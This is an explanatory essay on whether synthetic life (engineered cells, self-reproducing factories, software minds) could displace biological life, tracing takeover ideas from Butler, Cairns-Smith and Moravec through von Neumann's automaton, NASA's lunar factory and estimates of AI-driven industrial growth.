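# Could synthetic life displace biological life? The proposed routes and how far each one holds

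## What counts as synthetic life, and what displacement would mean

Synthetic life would displace biological life if things that people designed or manufactured took the place that organisms now hold on Earth. Some writers have proposed that industrial and technological development could lead to this in the long run. Proposed successors include industry that reproduces itself, machine intelligences, human minds copied into software, and engineered organisms. The idea goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. Some later authors have tried to work out how the change would happen and how fast. Others have welcomed it, denied that it is coming, or asked why anyone would want it.

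Biological life, or organic life, means cellular organisms descended from Earth's existing lineages. Synthetic life means designed or manufactured systems that maintain themselves, reproduce and can evolve, whatever their material. Whether anything yet fits this definition depends on how strictly one reads it.

### Three criteria for life

Biologists have never agreed on what life is. Edward Trifonov compared 123 published definitions and reduced them to "self-reproduction with variations", as Stepney (2025) recounts in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a survey of attempts to create life inside computers. NASA uses "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", which may include viruses and exclude mules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life*. Because NASA's definition requires a chemical system, it would also exclude machines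 regardless of what they can do.

The biochemist Franklin Harold offered a more general definition that joins two traditions, the study of how populations evolve and the study of how an organism keeps itself going. The central term in the second tradition is autopoiesis, or self-making, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. They defined it as a network of processes that produces components, which continually regenerate the network and form the boundary that makes it a distinct thing in space (quoted in full in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, 2026).

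Stepney objects that Harold's definition mixes levels, since autopoiesis is an abstract property and Darwinian evolution is a mechanism, and she lists separate requirements. The two traditions together still give three working criteria for a first sorting of cases. A system maintains itself if it makes and repairs its own parts, taking only raw materials and energy from outside. It reproduces if it makes further systems like itself. It has heredity with variation if its offspring inherit its features, with differences that affect how well they do. Stepney, following the chemist Steven Benner, separates being alive, a property of individuals, from life, which is a whole system of them. This distinction resolves the puzzle of the sterile mule, which is alive as an individual and belongs to a system that reproduces.

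Benner also holds that engineered life need not evolve by Darwinian means, since its makers can supply the changes. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark uses this difference to sort life into three stages. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, gets both its hardware and its software from evolution. Life 2.0, of which humans are the main example, inherits its hardware but rewrites much of its software by learning. Life 3.0 would redesign its hardware as well, and nothing on Earth does that yet. The stages are based on how much of itself a system can redesign, not on whether it can make its own spare parts, which matters at least as much for displacement.

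### Cells, machines and programs

The philosopher Mark Bedau divides artificial life into wet (engineered cells), hard (machinery) and soft (software, which would include any software minds). *Epistemology of synthetic biology* applies this scheme to laboratory-made organisms. At the end of 2026, the three kinds differ greatly in how well they meet the three criteria.

| | Self-maintenance | Reproduction | Heredity with variation |
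|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium with a synthetic genome | Yes, in a nutrient medium | Yes | Yes |
| Cell assembled from molecules (SpudCell) | No | For about five divisions, with supplies | Partial; researchers supply the variation |
| Ordinary robot | No | No | No |
| Industrial economy | Only if people count as parts | It grows but has no offspring | Among products and firms only |
| Self-copying program | No | Yes | Yes, though novelty runs out |

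Work on engineered cells has advanced furthest. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States assembled a synthetic chromosome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* in yeast and transplanted it into a cell of a related species (*Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*). Later versions lack about half the genome. *Trimming the genomic fat* reports that the reduced strain has 531,000 base pairs and doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for the original. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) let a close relative of that strain, with 493 genes, evolve for 2,000 generations. Genome reduction had lowered its fitness by 53%, measured in competition with the fuller strain. After 300 days, undesigned mutations had restored nearly all of the lost fitness.

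So one organism meets all three criteria, but it would be an odd successor to biological life, because a planet full of such cells would still be populated by bacteria. Its sequence is an edited copy of a natural one, and the first cell to carry the synthetic chromosome was an ordinary living bacterium, so it falls under both definitions.

A cell assembled from separate molecules would be a clearer case of synthetic life. In July 2026, Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their groups announced SpudCell (University of Minnesota, *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, 2026), a membrane bag with a genome of 90,000 base pairs on seven pieces of DNA. It grows, copies its DNA and divides. It is still "not alive by any definition" (Quanta Magazine, *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, 2026), because it has no genes for metabolism and depends on fatty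 bubbles that fuse with it and release sugar, enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins.

SpudCell's ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli*, and they wear out. Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that the cells falter after five rounds of division, when only about 30% of them still carry the whole genome. A faster-growing variant outcompeted the original within those five generations, but the researchers had introduced that variation themselves because the enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few errors to produce any.

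Researchers can also design working viruses, but these viruses cannot maintain themselves. A team under Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs the team managed to build, 16 worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). All 16 need a living bacterium to copy them.

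An ordinary robot meets none of the criteria. It may recharge itself and avoid damage, but when a bearing wears out, the replacement comes from somebody else's factory. *Identity and Self as Physical Signatures of Life in Dictyostelium* (2026) makes the point with a computer that guards its own configuration against viruses. The computer carries out a policy that somebody else wrote, whereas in an organism, the thing being protected and the processes that protect it define each other. The part of this argument that depends on where the policy came from excludes too much, since it would also rule out a bacterium that chemists had designed from scratch. Mutual definition is the better test. A robot that made its own replacement parts from ore it had mined and refined would come close to passing it, whoever wrote its first program.

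No robot does this. Stepney describes a thriving field of self-assembling robots whose products hardly anyone regards as alive. Xenobots, which Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) discuss in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, replicate in a dish and heal after damage. But they are made of frog cells arranged to a computer's design, and the cells do the healing.

Industry as a whole comes closer to maintaining itself than any single robot does. Steelworks supply the steel for new steelworks, and power stations run the plants that build turbines. But the economy maintains itself only if people count as part of it, which makes it a hybrid with organisms among its working parts. Very little of it would run for long unattended.

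The nearest cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy are insect colonies and Gaia, James Lovelock's proposal that Earth's interlocking ecosystems form a single self-regulating entity. Critics objected that Earth could not evolve. The usual reason given is that there is no population of Earths for selection to act on, and the same problem applies to a single global economy. Firms within it copy designs, alter them and drop the ones that fail, so there is heredity with variation among products, but the economy as a whole has no offspring. A compact set of factories that could build a second set would have offspring, which is why self-reproducing factories interest anyone who takes displacement seriously.

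### Why software falls short

Programs that copy themselves are the opposite of industry in that they reproduce easily but do not maintain themselves. In Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, small programs competed for processor time. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying code, others evolved defences, and an arms race followed. Ray considered a system alive if it replicates itself and keeps evolving new forms without end. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that Tierra does not meet the second condition. Ray also wrote the first replicator by hand. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports that platforms for evolving complex behaviour typically start with a handwritten replicator or have reproduction built in, though Stepney lists a few systems in which replicators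 emerged from scratch.

Some theorists think that software could never qualify as life. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that the explanation for why any part of an organism exists lies inside the organism, while for a machine it always lies outside, and that a running program is a machine. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) similarly argues that AI cannot become something that produces itself, however many parameters it has, because people fix an algorithm's instructions and computing environment in advance. Stepney, however, cites a review by Barry McMullin, who found that programmers had successfully run Maturana and Varela's abstract model of autopoiesis, or self-production, on a computer. Stepney does not settle the dispute but assumes that virtual life is possible.

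The dispute over what counts as life matters less for displacement than it seems to. *Life's Mechanism* notes that software exists as physical states of memory cells. No program yet makes those cells. To outlast organisms, a program would need a supply of hardware that doesn't depend on them, whether or not the program counts as alive.

Even under an abstract definition of life, Stepney finds that no virtual system yet fully qualifies. Stepney's definition is stricter than the three working criteria and requires autopoiesis, agency (the pursuit of goals that the system sets itself) and open-ended adaptation. Researchers tend to study one mechanism at a time and hard-code the rest, and mechanisms from different virtual worlds rarely fit together. Open-endedness is especially hard because, on the definition Stepney adopts, a system must keep producing novelties that change the model used to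 describe it, and a simulation with fixed code can only explore the possibilities that code allows. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) accepts this verdict and identifies two recurring weaknesses, the neglect of thermodynamics and the brittleness of symbolic code. Stepney allows that a system can be partially alive. One can assess this by identifying which requirements the system meets by itself, which its programmer supplies and which are missing.

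Language models have not changed the situation much. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) shows how they could be fitted to the old definitions if cloning a model counts as reproduction, computing resources as energy, and error correction as part of self-maintenance. These substitutions leave out the data centre and the people who work in it. *OpenLife* (2026), which concerns autonomous agents that run on language models, sets a stricter requirement that an agent's own activity contribute to its continued existence. An agent that earned money and rented its own servers would arguably meet this requirement, but it would still need technicians and chip factories, as would an uploaded human mind, if one existed.

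### What biological life could lose

Displacement comes in three degrees. In the mildest, organisms lose some of their share of the planet's land, energy and matter. For example, when a container port is built over an estuary, reeds and fish lose their habitat, though people still run the port.

Loss of control can happen without any loss of biomass. Cattle outweigh all the world's wild mammals combined, yet they have no say in what happens to them. Humanity could end up in the same position, numerous and well fed while machines make every important decision.

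The last degree is loss of existence, which can happen without anything taking control. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, might kill off a great many plants and animals without any mind directing them.

Each degree also has a scope, which may be humans alone or all organisms. If people stopped having children and left the world to machines that looked after the forests, humanity would be gone but most of biological life would be much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions thinkers who look forward to the replacement of humans by artificial intelligence, and this future would satisfy them. Displacing all organisms would be much harder, because it would also mean eliminating the bacteria that live kilometres down in the rock. An argument that humans will go extinct is therefore not enough to show that all biological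 life will be displaced.

### Four conditions for a destination

Synthetic life replaces biological life only if it persists in its place. Killing every organism on Earth would not be enough, since machines that did so and then rusted would leave an empty planet. Four conditions have to hold for synthetic life to be the long-run outcome.

1. The synthetic form can sustain itself without organisms. SpudCell fails here on account of its borrowed ribosomes, and industry on account of its workers.
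2. Something drives its growth. Natural selection could do it, or commercial competition, or people who want the outcome. A machine that can reproduce and has no reason to will stay where it is.
3. Nothing holds it back. Shortages of material or energy might, and so might laws, deliberate defence, or organisms that simply do the job more cheaply.
4. The result lasts. The successor has to survive its own accumulating errors, wars and accidents over very long periods, and organisms must not return to take the ground back.

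All four conditions must hold together, so the claim is more demanding than any one of them. Someone who gave each condition a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole claim a 24% chance. They are probably not independent, because machinery that can make all its own parts is also closer to lasting. The first condition matters more for some degrees of displacement than for others. Machines could take control while still relying on human technicians, as long as the technicians kept working, but they would have to meet the condition in full before they could do without organisms altogether.

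## Genetic takeover: how a new carrier of heredity could replace the old one

Writers who expect machines to replace organisms often appeal to genetic takeover, a process that may have happened earlier in the history of life. A carrier of heredity is the material that stores inherited information and passes it on, as DNA does today. In a genetic takeover, a second carrier starts out serving the first, becomes indispensable to it and finally replaces it. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed such a takeover in 1982 to explain where DNA came from. Samuel Butler had described a very similar process more than a century earlier.

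### Butler's machines

Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, his 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, he treated machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He argued that machines had been shaped by their usefulness to people, as organisms were by natural selection. His example was the watch, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would eventually serve machines as intellect had served humans.

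Butler expected humans to lose control and to live rather well afterwards. Machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. If mankind died out, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without any animals, or worse. Butler was inconsistent about how long this dependence would last. In one passage he said that machines would always need people in order to reproduce, but a few lines later he allowed that they might develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

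Butler returned to the problem in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of Victorian ideas about self-reproducing machinery, covers the chapters that present an imaginary treatise on the danger. The treatise answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system by comparing them to red clover, which needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. It counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system and suggests that people may be part of the machines'. It also argues that a machine doesn't have to copy itself alone. Most ants in a colony never breed, and a complicated machine resembles "a city or society" in which specialised members produce the others.

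Butler's comparison with bees and clover shows that a thing can reproduce even if it needs help, but it doesn't support the idea that machines could replace people. If people are part of the machines' reproductive system, as bees are part of the clover's, then machines will die out when people do. Butler made machines seem more lifelike by making them more dependent on humans. George Eliot removed that dependence in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), whose narrator imagines machines that achieve "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction". Humans then die out and leave the planet to machines without consciousness.

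It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers read the machine chapters as a satire on Darwin. Butler denied it and wrote to Darwin that his real target was Joseph Butler's theological work *The Analogy of Religion*, so the chapters may partly be a joke about how far a loose analogy can be taken. They don't explain how a dependent newcomer would become independent.

### Clay, RNA and DNA

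Cairns-Smith, of the University of Glasgow, offered one for a very different case. In modern cells, nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) carry the inherited information and proteins do most of the chemical work, and a cell cannot make either without the other. *Clays and the Origin of Life* (Kloprogge and Hartman, 2022) recounts that biologists who learned this in the 1960s concluded that something simpler must have come first. Most looked for it among nucleic acids or proteins, but Cairns-Smith looked at crystals, which grow by adding layers that follow the pattern of the old ones. He proposed that the first genes were irregularities in clay crystals, and that the takeover then went through four steps.

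1. **Host.** Clay crystals grow, break up and seed new crystals, which inherit their irregularities. Crystals whose patterns suit the local conditions become more common.
2. **Useful newcomer.** Organic molecules stick to the crystals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage reproduced on the website *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, compares them to fleas. Some of these molecules happen to help the crystals replicate, so crystals that carry them do better.
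3. **Dependence.** Chains of organic molecules begin to carry inherited information of their own, at first with the clay as their template. The organism now has two hereditary materials, and it relies more and more on the newer one.
4. **Loss of the host.** The chains become able to replicate away from the mineral surface. *The Origin of Life*, a review of models and data, suggests that a change in the local geochemistry may have released them. Clay drops out, and nucleic acids carry on alone.

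Each change in this sequence spreads because it helps the clay organism at the time, even though the changes eventually leave the clay with no function. The scheme appeals to people who think about machines because it allows a host to bring about its own replacement through a series of improvements.

Cairns-Smith worked out in detail every step of his hypothesis for how life began, but experiments have not supported it, according to *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* (Westall and colleagues, 2023). One group published results that seemed to confirm it, but nobody could replicate them. Minerals remain central to research on the origin of life, though researchers now study them mainly as surfaces and catalysts. *The role of minerals in prebiotic evolution* describes them as active participants in the chemistry that preceded life, and counts more than 420 mineral species on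 Earth over four billion years ago.

The physicist Paul Davies, quoted on the website *The Origin of Life*, found very little evidence for clay life but judged the basic principle of a takeover sound. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) describes takeovers as a series of "hardware upgrades", possibly from a simpler chain molecule to RNA, and then from RNA to the present system of DNA and protein. The step from RNA to DNA and protein has the best support. According to *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018), biologists generally accept that early life was based on RNA, which can both store information and speed up reactions.

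But every cell still needs RNA. It copies its genes into RNA to use them, and RNA forms the working core of the ribosomes that build its proteins. Outside some viruses, DNA took over long-term storage, while RNA kept most of its other functions. So in the takeover that most probably did happen, the new carrier still depends on the old one.

### Moravec's takeover by culture

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that another takeover had already begun, in which culture was replacing its host, the human body and the genes that build it. By culture he meant everything that people pass on outside their genes, whether in brains, libraries or computers. He presented the idea in a paper, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, at a 1987 workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, and developed it in *Mind Children* (1988).

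Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, explains why culture was useful to its host. Genetic evolution needs a new body for each experiment, whereas an animal that learns can try many behaviours in one lifetime and, with language, pass on the results. Humans and culture came to depend on each other. Moravec predicted that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture would then no longer need humans.

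Moravec also estimated when machines would be clever enough. The retina sends results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly ten results a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result from a television picture, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the brain. Since the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and personal computers in about forty.

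Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power early, in the 2000s. His scaling from retina to brain is rough, but even an exact figure would cover only thinking. His condition for a takeover also includes maintenance and reproduction, which no amount of processing power directly provides.

Some evolutionary theorists deny that culture can break free of genes. In a passage quoted on the blog On Memetics, they argue that if culture spreads at the expense of people's genetic fitness, selection will favour genes that make people choosier about what they learn, and this will bring culture back into line with genetic fitness. The blogger replies that Cairns-Smith had already described how a takeover could happen. A possible mechanism is a weak answer on its own, and a better one is that genes can constrain culture only while culture needs brains. Selection on human genes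 can change how humans learn, over many generations, but it cannot constrain machines that learn from other machines and can build their own replacements. Whether genes keep their control over culture therefore depends on whether machines gain the ability to replace themselves, which they still lack.

Moravec's takeover would also be limited to humans. Human genes would lose their role in carrying culture forward, but an oak's genes never had that role, and a robot that could do everything a person does would still not do what an oak does. Machines would replace DNA as a whole only if they also displaced organisms like the oak, by taking their land or sunlight or poisoning their soil.

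Information can also remain in one carrier after it enters another. Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, uses smallpox as an example. Vaccination eliminated the virus from humans in the 1970s, but its genome sequence, about 185,000 letters long, is stored in computer files. Adleman worries that somebody could turn the files back into a virus. If machines displaced organisms, they might keep the organisms' genomes on record, and heredity could then move back from silicon to cells.

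### Successors as children

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec wrote that humanity will either have produced a worthy successor or have transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saw little sense in thinking of people and intelligent machines as "us" and "them". Surgeons already replace worn-out organs, and in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) he expected them to move on to parts of the brain and eventually to all of it, by which time people would have made themselves into machines. He concluded that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children", and borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for the intelligent machines of the future.

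Calling the machines "children" changes how people feel about the takeover but doesn't make it more likely. Children normally outlive their parents, and hardly anyone calls that displacement. Minsky uses the word for two different cases. In the first, a person whose brain is replaced piece by piece might survive as a machine, if that is possible. In the second, engineers design new minds to think a million times faster than humans, and those minds would inherit only what the engineers chose to put in. In both cases machines might inherit human thought, but the rest of nature would have no descendants.

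Minsky imagined a general-purpose machine that builds things atom by atom and takes a week to copy itself. He took the first machine for granted. Starting from that one, thirty doublings would produce about a billion machines in thirty weeks.

### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore generalised the scheme. In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) argues that a product of one replicator can become the copying machinery of the next. Her first replicator is the gene, and her second is the meme, Richard Dawkins's word for whatever people copy from one another, such as songs, skills and stories. Genes built human bodies, and humans began to copy memes. Memes led to computers, and computers are beginning to copy, vary and select digital information by themselves. She called this information the third replicator, or "temes", which she later renamed "tremes".

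Blackmore's test for a new replicator is that copying, variation and selection must all happen without people. In 2010 the roboticist Alan Winfield objected that online material was mainly human culture in digital form, and Blackmore agreed that most of the internet failed her test. She guessed that the amount of information that passed was tiny but growing. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* reports a later talk in which she argued that machines now met the test, citing programs that vary and select advertisements. Her claim has since become easier to defend, because language models write text, rank it and learn from text that other models wrote.

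Winfield also described robots in his Bristol laboratory that imitate one another's movements. The copies are imperfect and the robots choose which ones to repeat, so behaviours evolve among them. He said this was no cause for worry because the batteries last about an hour and a half.

The robots show that information can evolve among machines while people still make them and charge their batteries, a dependence that Blackmore's test leaves out. Blackmore conceded that people were still needed, "not least to run the power stations". William Benzon, another commentator on her essay, doubted that existing machines were autonomous enough. He suggested that a 1980 NASA proposal for a self-replicating factory on the Moon was a better thought experiment.

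### Takeover or partnership

In a reply to one of her readers, Blackmore suggested that people might end up as little more than energy suppliers inside a larger system, as mitochondria did. This is an odd comparison for a theory of takeover. Mitochondria were free-living bacteria until another cell took them in, and they now provide most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus or disappeared. They can no longer live alone, and very few of their hosts could live without them. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants, have a similar history. The first three steps of a takeover happened here, but the fourth has not happened in more than a billion years.

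| Case | What the newcomer provided | Can the newcomer reproduce without the host? | What happened to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay and nucleic acids (hypothetical) | Help with crystal replication | Yes, in the end | Lost all role in life |
| RNA and DNA (inferred) | More stable storage | No | Lost long-term storage, kept other work |
| Host cells and mitochondria | Energy | No | Survived and spread |
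| People and machines | Labour, memory, calculation | Not so far | Undecided |

Only in the hypothetical case does the host disappear. These cases are too few to support a forecast, but they show that usefulness and dependence can lead to more than one result. The RNA case also shows that the older partner can lose its leading role and still be necessary. For humans, that would mean losing control but continuing to exist, roughly as Butler predicted in 1863.

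Engineers can deliberately make machines more independent, which favours a takeover. Evolution could not plan this for mitochondria, and it made them less independent. Engineers can identify the jobs that still need people and automate them one by one, and they have commercial reasons to do so. They can also choose to leave some of those jobs to people, whereas nothing in the clay scenario could have chosen to limit the takeover.

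Of the four conditions for synthetic life to replace biological life, the analogy supports the second, that something drives the newcomer's growth. The host drives it because the newcomer is useful to it at every stage, and nobody has to want the final result. DNA's history also gives some support to the fourth condition, since it shows that a new carrier can last for billions of years. The analogy offers little on what might hold machines back, and it assumes the first condition, that they can sustain themselves without organisms. Cairns-Smith could leave that step to chemistry because a chain of nucleic acid is a small thing to copy, but a machine that reproduced without people would need mines, refineries and chip factories, or substitutes for them.

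## Factories that build factories: can industry reproduce without living things?

Butler supposed that people would one day give machines reproductive organs. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what those organs would have to do. Engineers and economists have since asked what a factory would need to build another factory, and how quickly such factories could multiply. Making every component without human help is much harder than working out the logic, and nobody has done it.

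### Von Neumann's automaton

Sceptics used to argue that no machine could make another as complex as itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a NASA report (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), gives the usual illustration, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. It also records a more abstract objection, that a machine needs a description of itself in order to copy itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

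Von Neumann answered both objections in a lecture that appeared in print as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He imagined a machine in a reservoir where spare parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers. It has four components:

- The constructor (A) builds any machine that an instruction describes.
- The copier (B) duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
- The controller (C) has A build the new machine and B copy the instruction. It then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
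- The instruction (I) describes A, B and C, but not itself.

The machine therefore uses its instruction in two ways. The constructor follows it to build a new A, B and C, with an empty slot for the instruction. The copier then duplicates the instruction without interpreting it, much as a photocopier duplicates a page in a foreign language. The machine needs both steps because its offspring couldn't reproduce without a copy of the instruction, and copying alone would only produce more instructions. Since the copier doesn't have to interpret the instruction, the instruction doesn't need to describe itself, which avoids the endless regress.

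Living cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy for their daughter cells. Von Neumann noticed that his instruction played roughly the part of a gene, and he had the scheme by 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He also saw how such machines could evolve if the instruction described an extra device, F, as well as A, B and C. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing. If the change is to the description of F, the machine can still reproduce, and its offspring inherit the altered description and build a different extra device. Descendants can become more complex than their ancestors because changes to the instruction can add complexity.

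A stored description is the simplest solution, but Richard Laing later showed that a machine could instead inspect an inactive twin and build from what it found, as Freitas and Gilbreath's report describes.

The argument so far concerns only logic. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, notes that von Neumann's scheme leaves out fuel and energy and gives the machine no way to maintain itself. The machine also takes finished parts from the reservoir, so it doesn't have to make them. Von Neumann knew how much depended on the choice of parts, since complicated enough parts make reproduction trivial. In an example from the NASA report, a robot "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A factory that starts with rock has to make the fuse, the robot and the tools used to make them.

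### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group tried to design a self-reproducing factory for the Moon. It would start from a "seed" of 100 tons, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) put at very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. Paving robots would melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig soil in a ring around the site and bring it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements. Other sections would make these into parts and assemble them into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would need about 1.7 megawatts and would make 100 tons of its own components a year.

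Whether the design works depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can produce without outside help. Closure also covers information, because a lunar factory that people steered from Earth could copy all its machinery and still depend on them completely.

Freitas and Zachary calculated closure for materials, element by element. The amount of soil that the plant must process to get enough of element *n* for one kilogram of machinery is

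R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which they set at 0.93. If one pass through the soil yields every element, the scarcest one relative to need determines the total. Machinery with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would require 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The lunar design used only 18 elements and required 45. In both cases more than 90% of the material came from the first 14 kilograms or less, and nearly all the digging went into the last few percent.

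Freitas and Zachary therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. These imports, which engineers called "vitamin parts", would likely be microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had estimated that lunar industry could reach 90 to 96% closure, but only considered factories that didn't copy themselves.

Measuring closure by mass also overstates how self-sufficient a factory is. Chips weigh almost nothing, but making them takes some of the most elaborate equipment in existence, so a factory that was 96% closed by weight could still lack most of the processes it needed. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University in Canada, sets a stricter standard of nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information, and counts the tools that make the components as well as the components themselves.

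Each added tool has parts of its own, which may require more tools. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts eventually stops growing if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. At an average of 0.9, the final list would be ten times as long as the first, and at one or more it would never end. The world economy's machines make all its other machines, with people's help, so a finite list exists. In 1981, no one knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and no one has since shown it by building one.

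If the seed worked, it would grow quickly. Freitas and Zachary estimated an output of about a million tons a year after ten years, assuming every finished machine immediately helped to build the next. If each factory instead worked alone on its own replica and doubled once a year, the output would be closer to 50,000 tons a year.

### From robot factories to an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to industry on Earth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to master mental work before physical work and divide what follows into three stages.

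At first, AI directs human workers, watching through phones or cameras and giving each person advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level, by multiplying a twofold gain from better work, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from people moving into manual jobs. Next, robots take over the manual work. A whole network of factories would make the parts for machines that make the parts for more machines, without any single robot copying itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines do the building.

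The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings of fully autonomous robots would take about a year each, though one passage in their appendix says a few years. They reach the estimate in two ways. First, American factories add value each year equal to about half the value of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten that. Second, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But new robots would need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise this figure to about a year.

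Later doublings could take days or weeks, in their view, because robots would get cheaper to make as production grew. They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so replicators with brains and bodies can evidently be that fast. But a rat gets amino acids and vitamins ready-made in its food, so it lives in something like von Neumann's reservoir, stocked by plants and microbes. Rats show how fast a body can assemble itself from good parts, not how fast industry could make robots starting with ore. The extrapolation from falling costs is also shaky, since it extends learning curves across a billionfold increase in the number of humanoid robots.

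### Binder's accounts

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) summarises a series of articles that starts from official statistics instead. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and asks how fast the rest of the economy could copy itself.

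His basic quantity is payback time, the time that the capital in a sector needs to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything it uses indirectly. If the payback time is T years, the sector can add at most 1/T of its own size per year, so

growth rate ≤ 1 / T

and the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T. NASA's seed had a payback time of one year. Its growth rate could therefore reach 1 a year, which means multiplying by about 2.7 annually if new machines start work at once.

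No sector grows alone, because steelworks need power stations and power stations need steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* handles this with input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables divide the economy into 398 sectors. Binder adds two more, for robots and computing, to do the work that people do now. For a given amount of output, the tables tell him how much of each product the sectors use up (A), how much wears out (D) and how much they need as standing equipment (B). If all output goes back into production and every sector grows at the same rate g, then

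(1 − A − D) × output = g × B × output

In an economy with one product, if each unit of output uses up 0.5 units, wears out 0.1 and requires 0.5 units of equipment, then g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 0.8 a year. With 400 sectors, A, B and D are large tables, and only one mix of industries achieves the maximum rate. That mix contains far more machinery and metal than today's economy and hardly any consumer goods.

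| Case | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with construction delays and costlier mining; plants at emergency pace | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency pace, no facilities for human workers, no construction delays | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, electrified and running on solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |
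| Cheapest mix of modern and older methods | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |
| Minimal solar energy system alone, with construction delays | 11 to 27 | 9 to 23 days |

The robots themselves hardly affect these rates. If a humanoid body costs $30,000 and works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour, as Binder supposes, it pays for itself in six weeks. Construction delays matter more. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that delays would lower the rate to 0.88 a year in an economy without offices and other facilities for people, even if builders matched the fastest times on record.

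Part 3 also finds that older methods of production would allow faster growth. Over the past seventy years, American industry has saved labour by using more machinery. If labour were nearly free, a steel mill from 1947, with many workers and little equipment, would be the better choice. The highest growth rate the US economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

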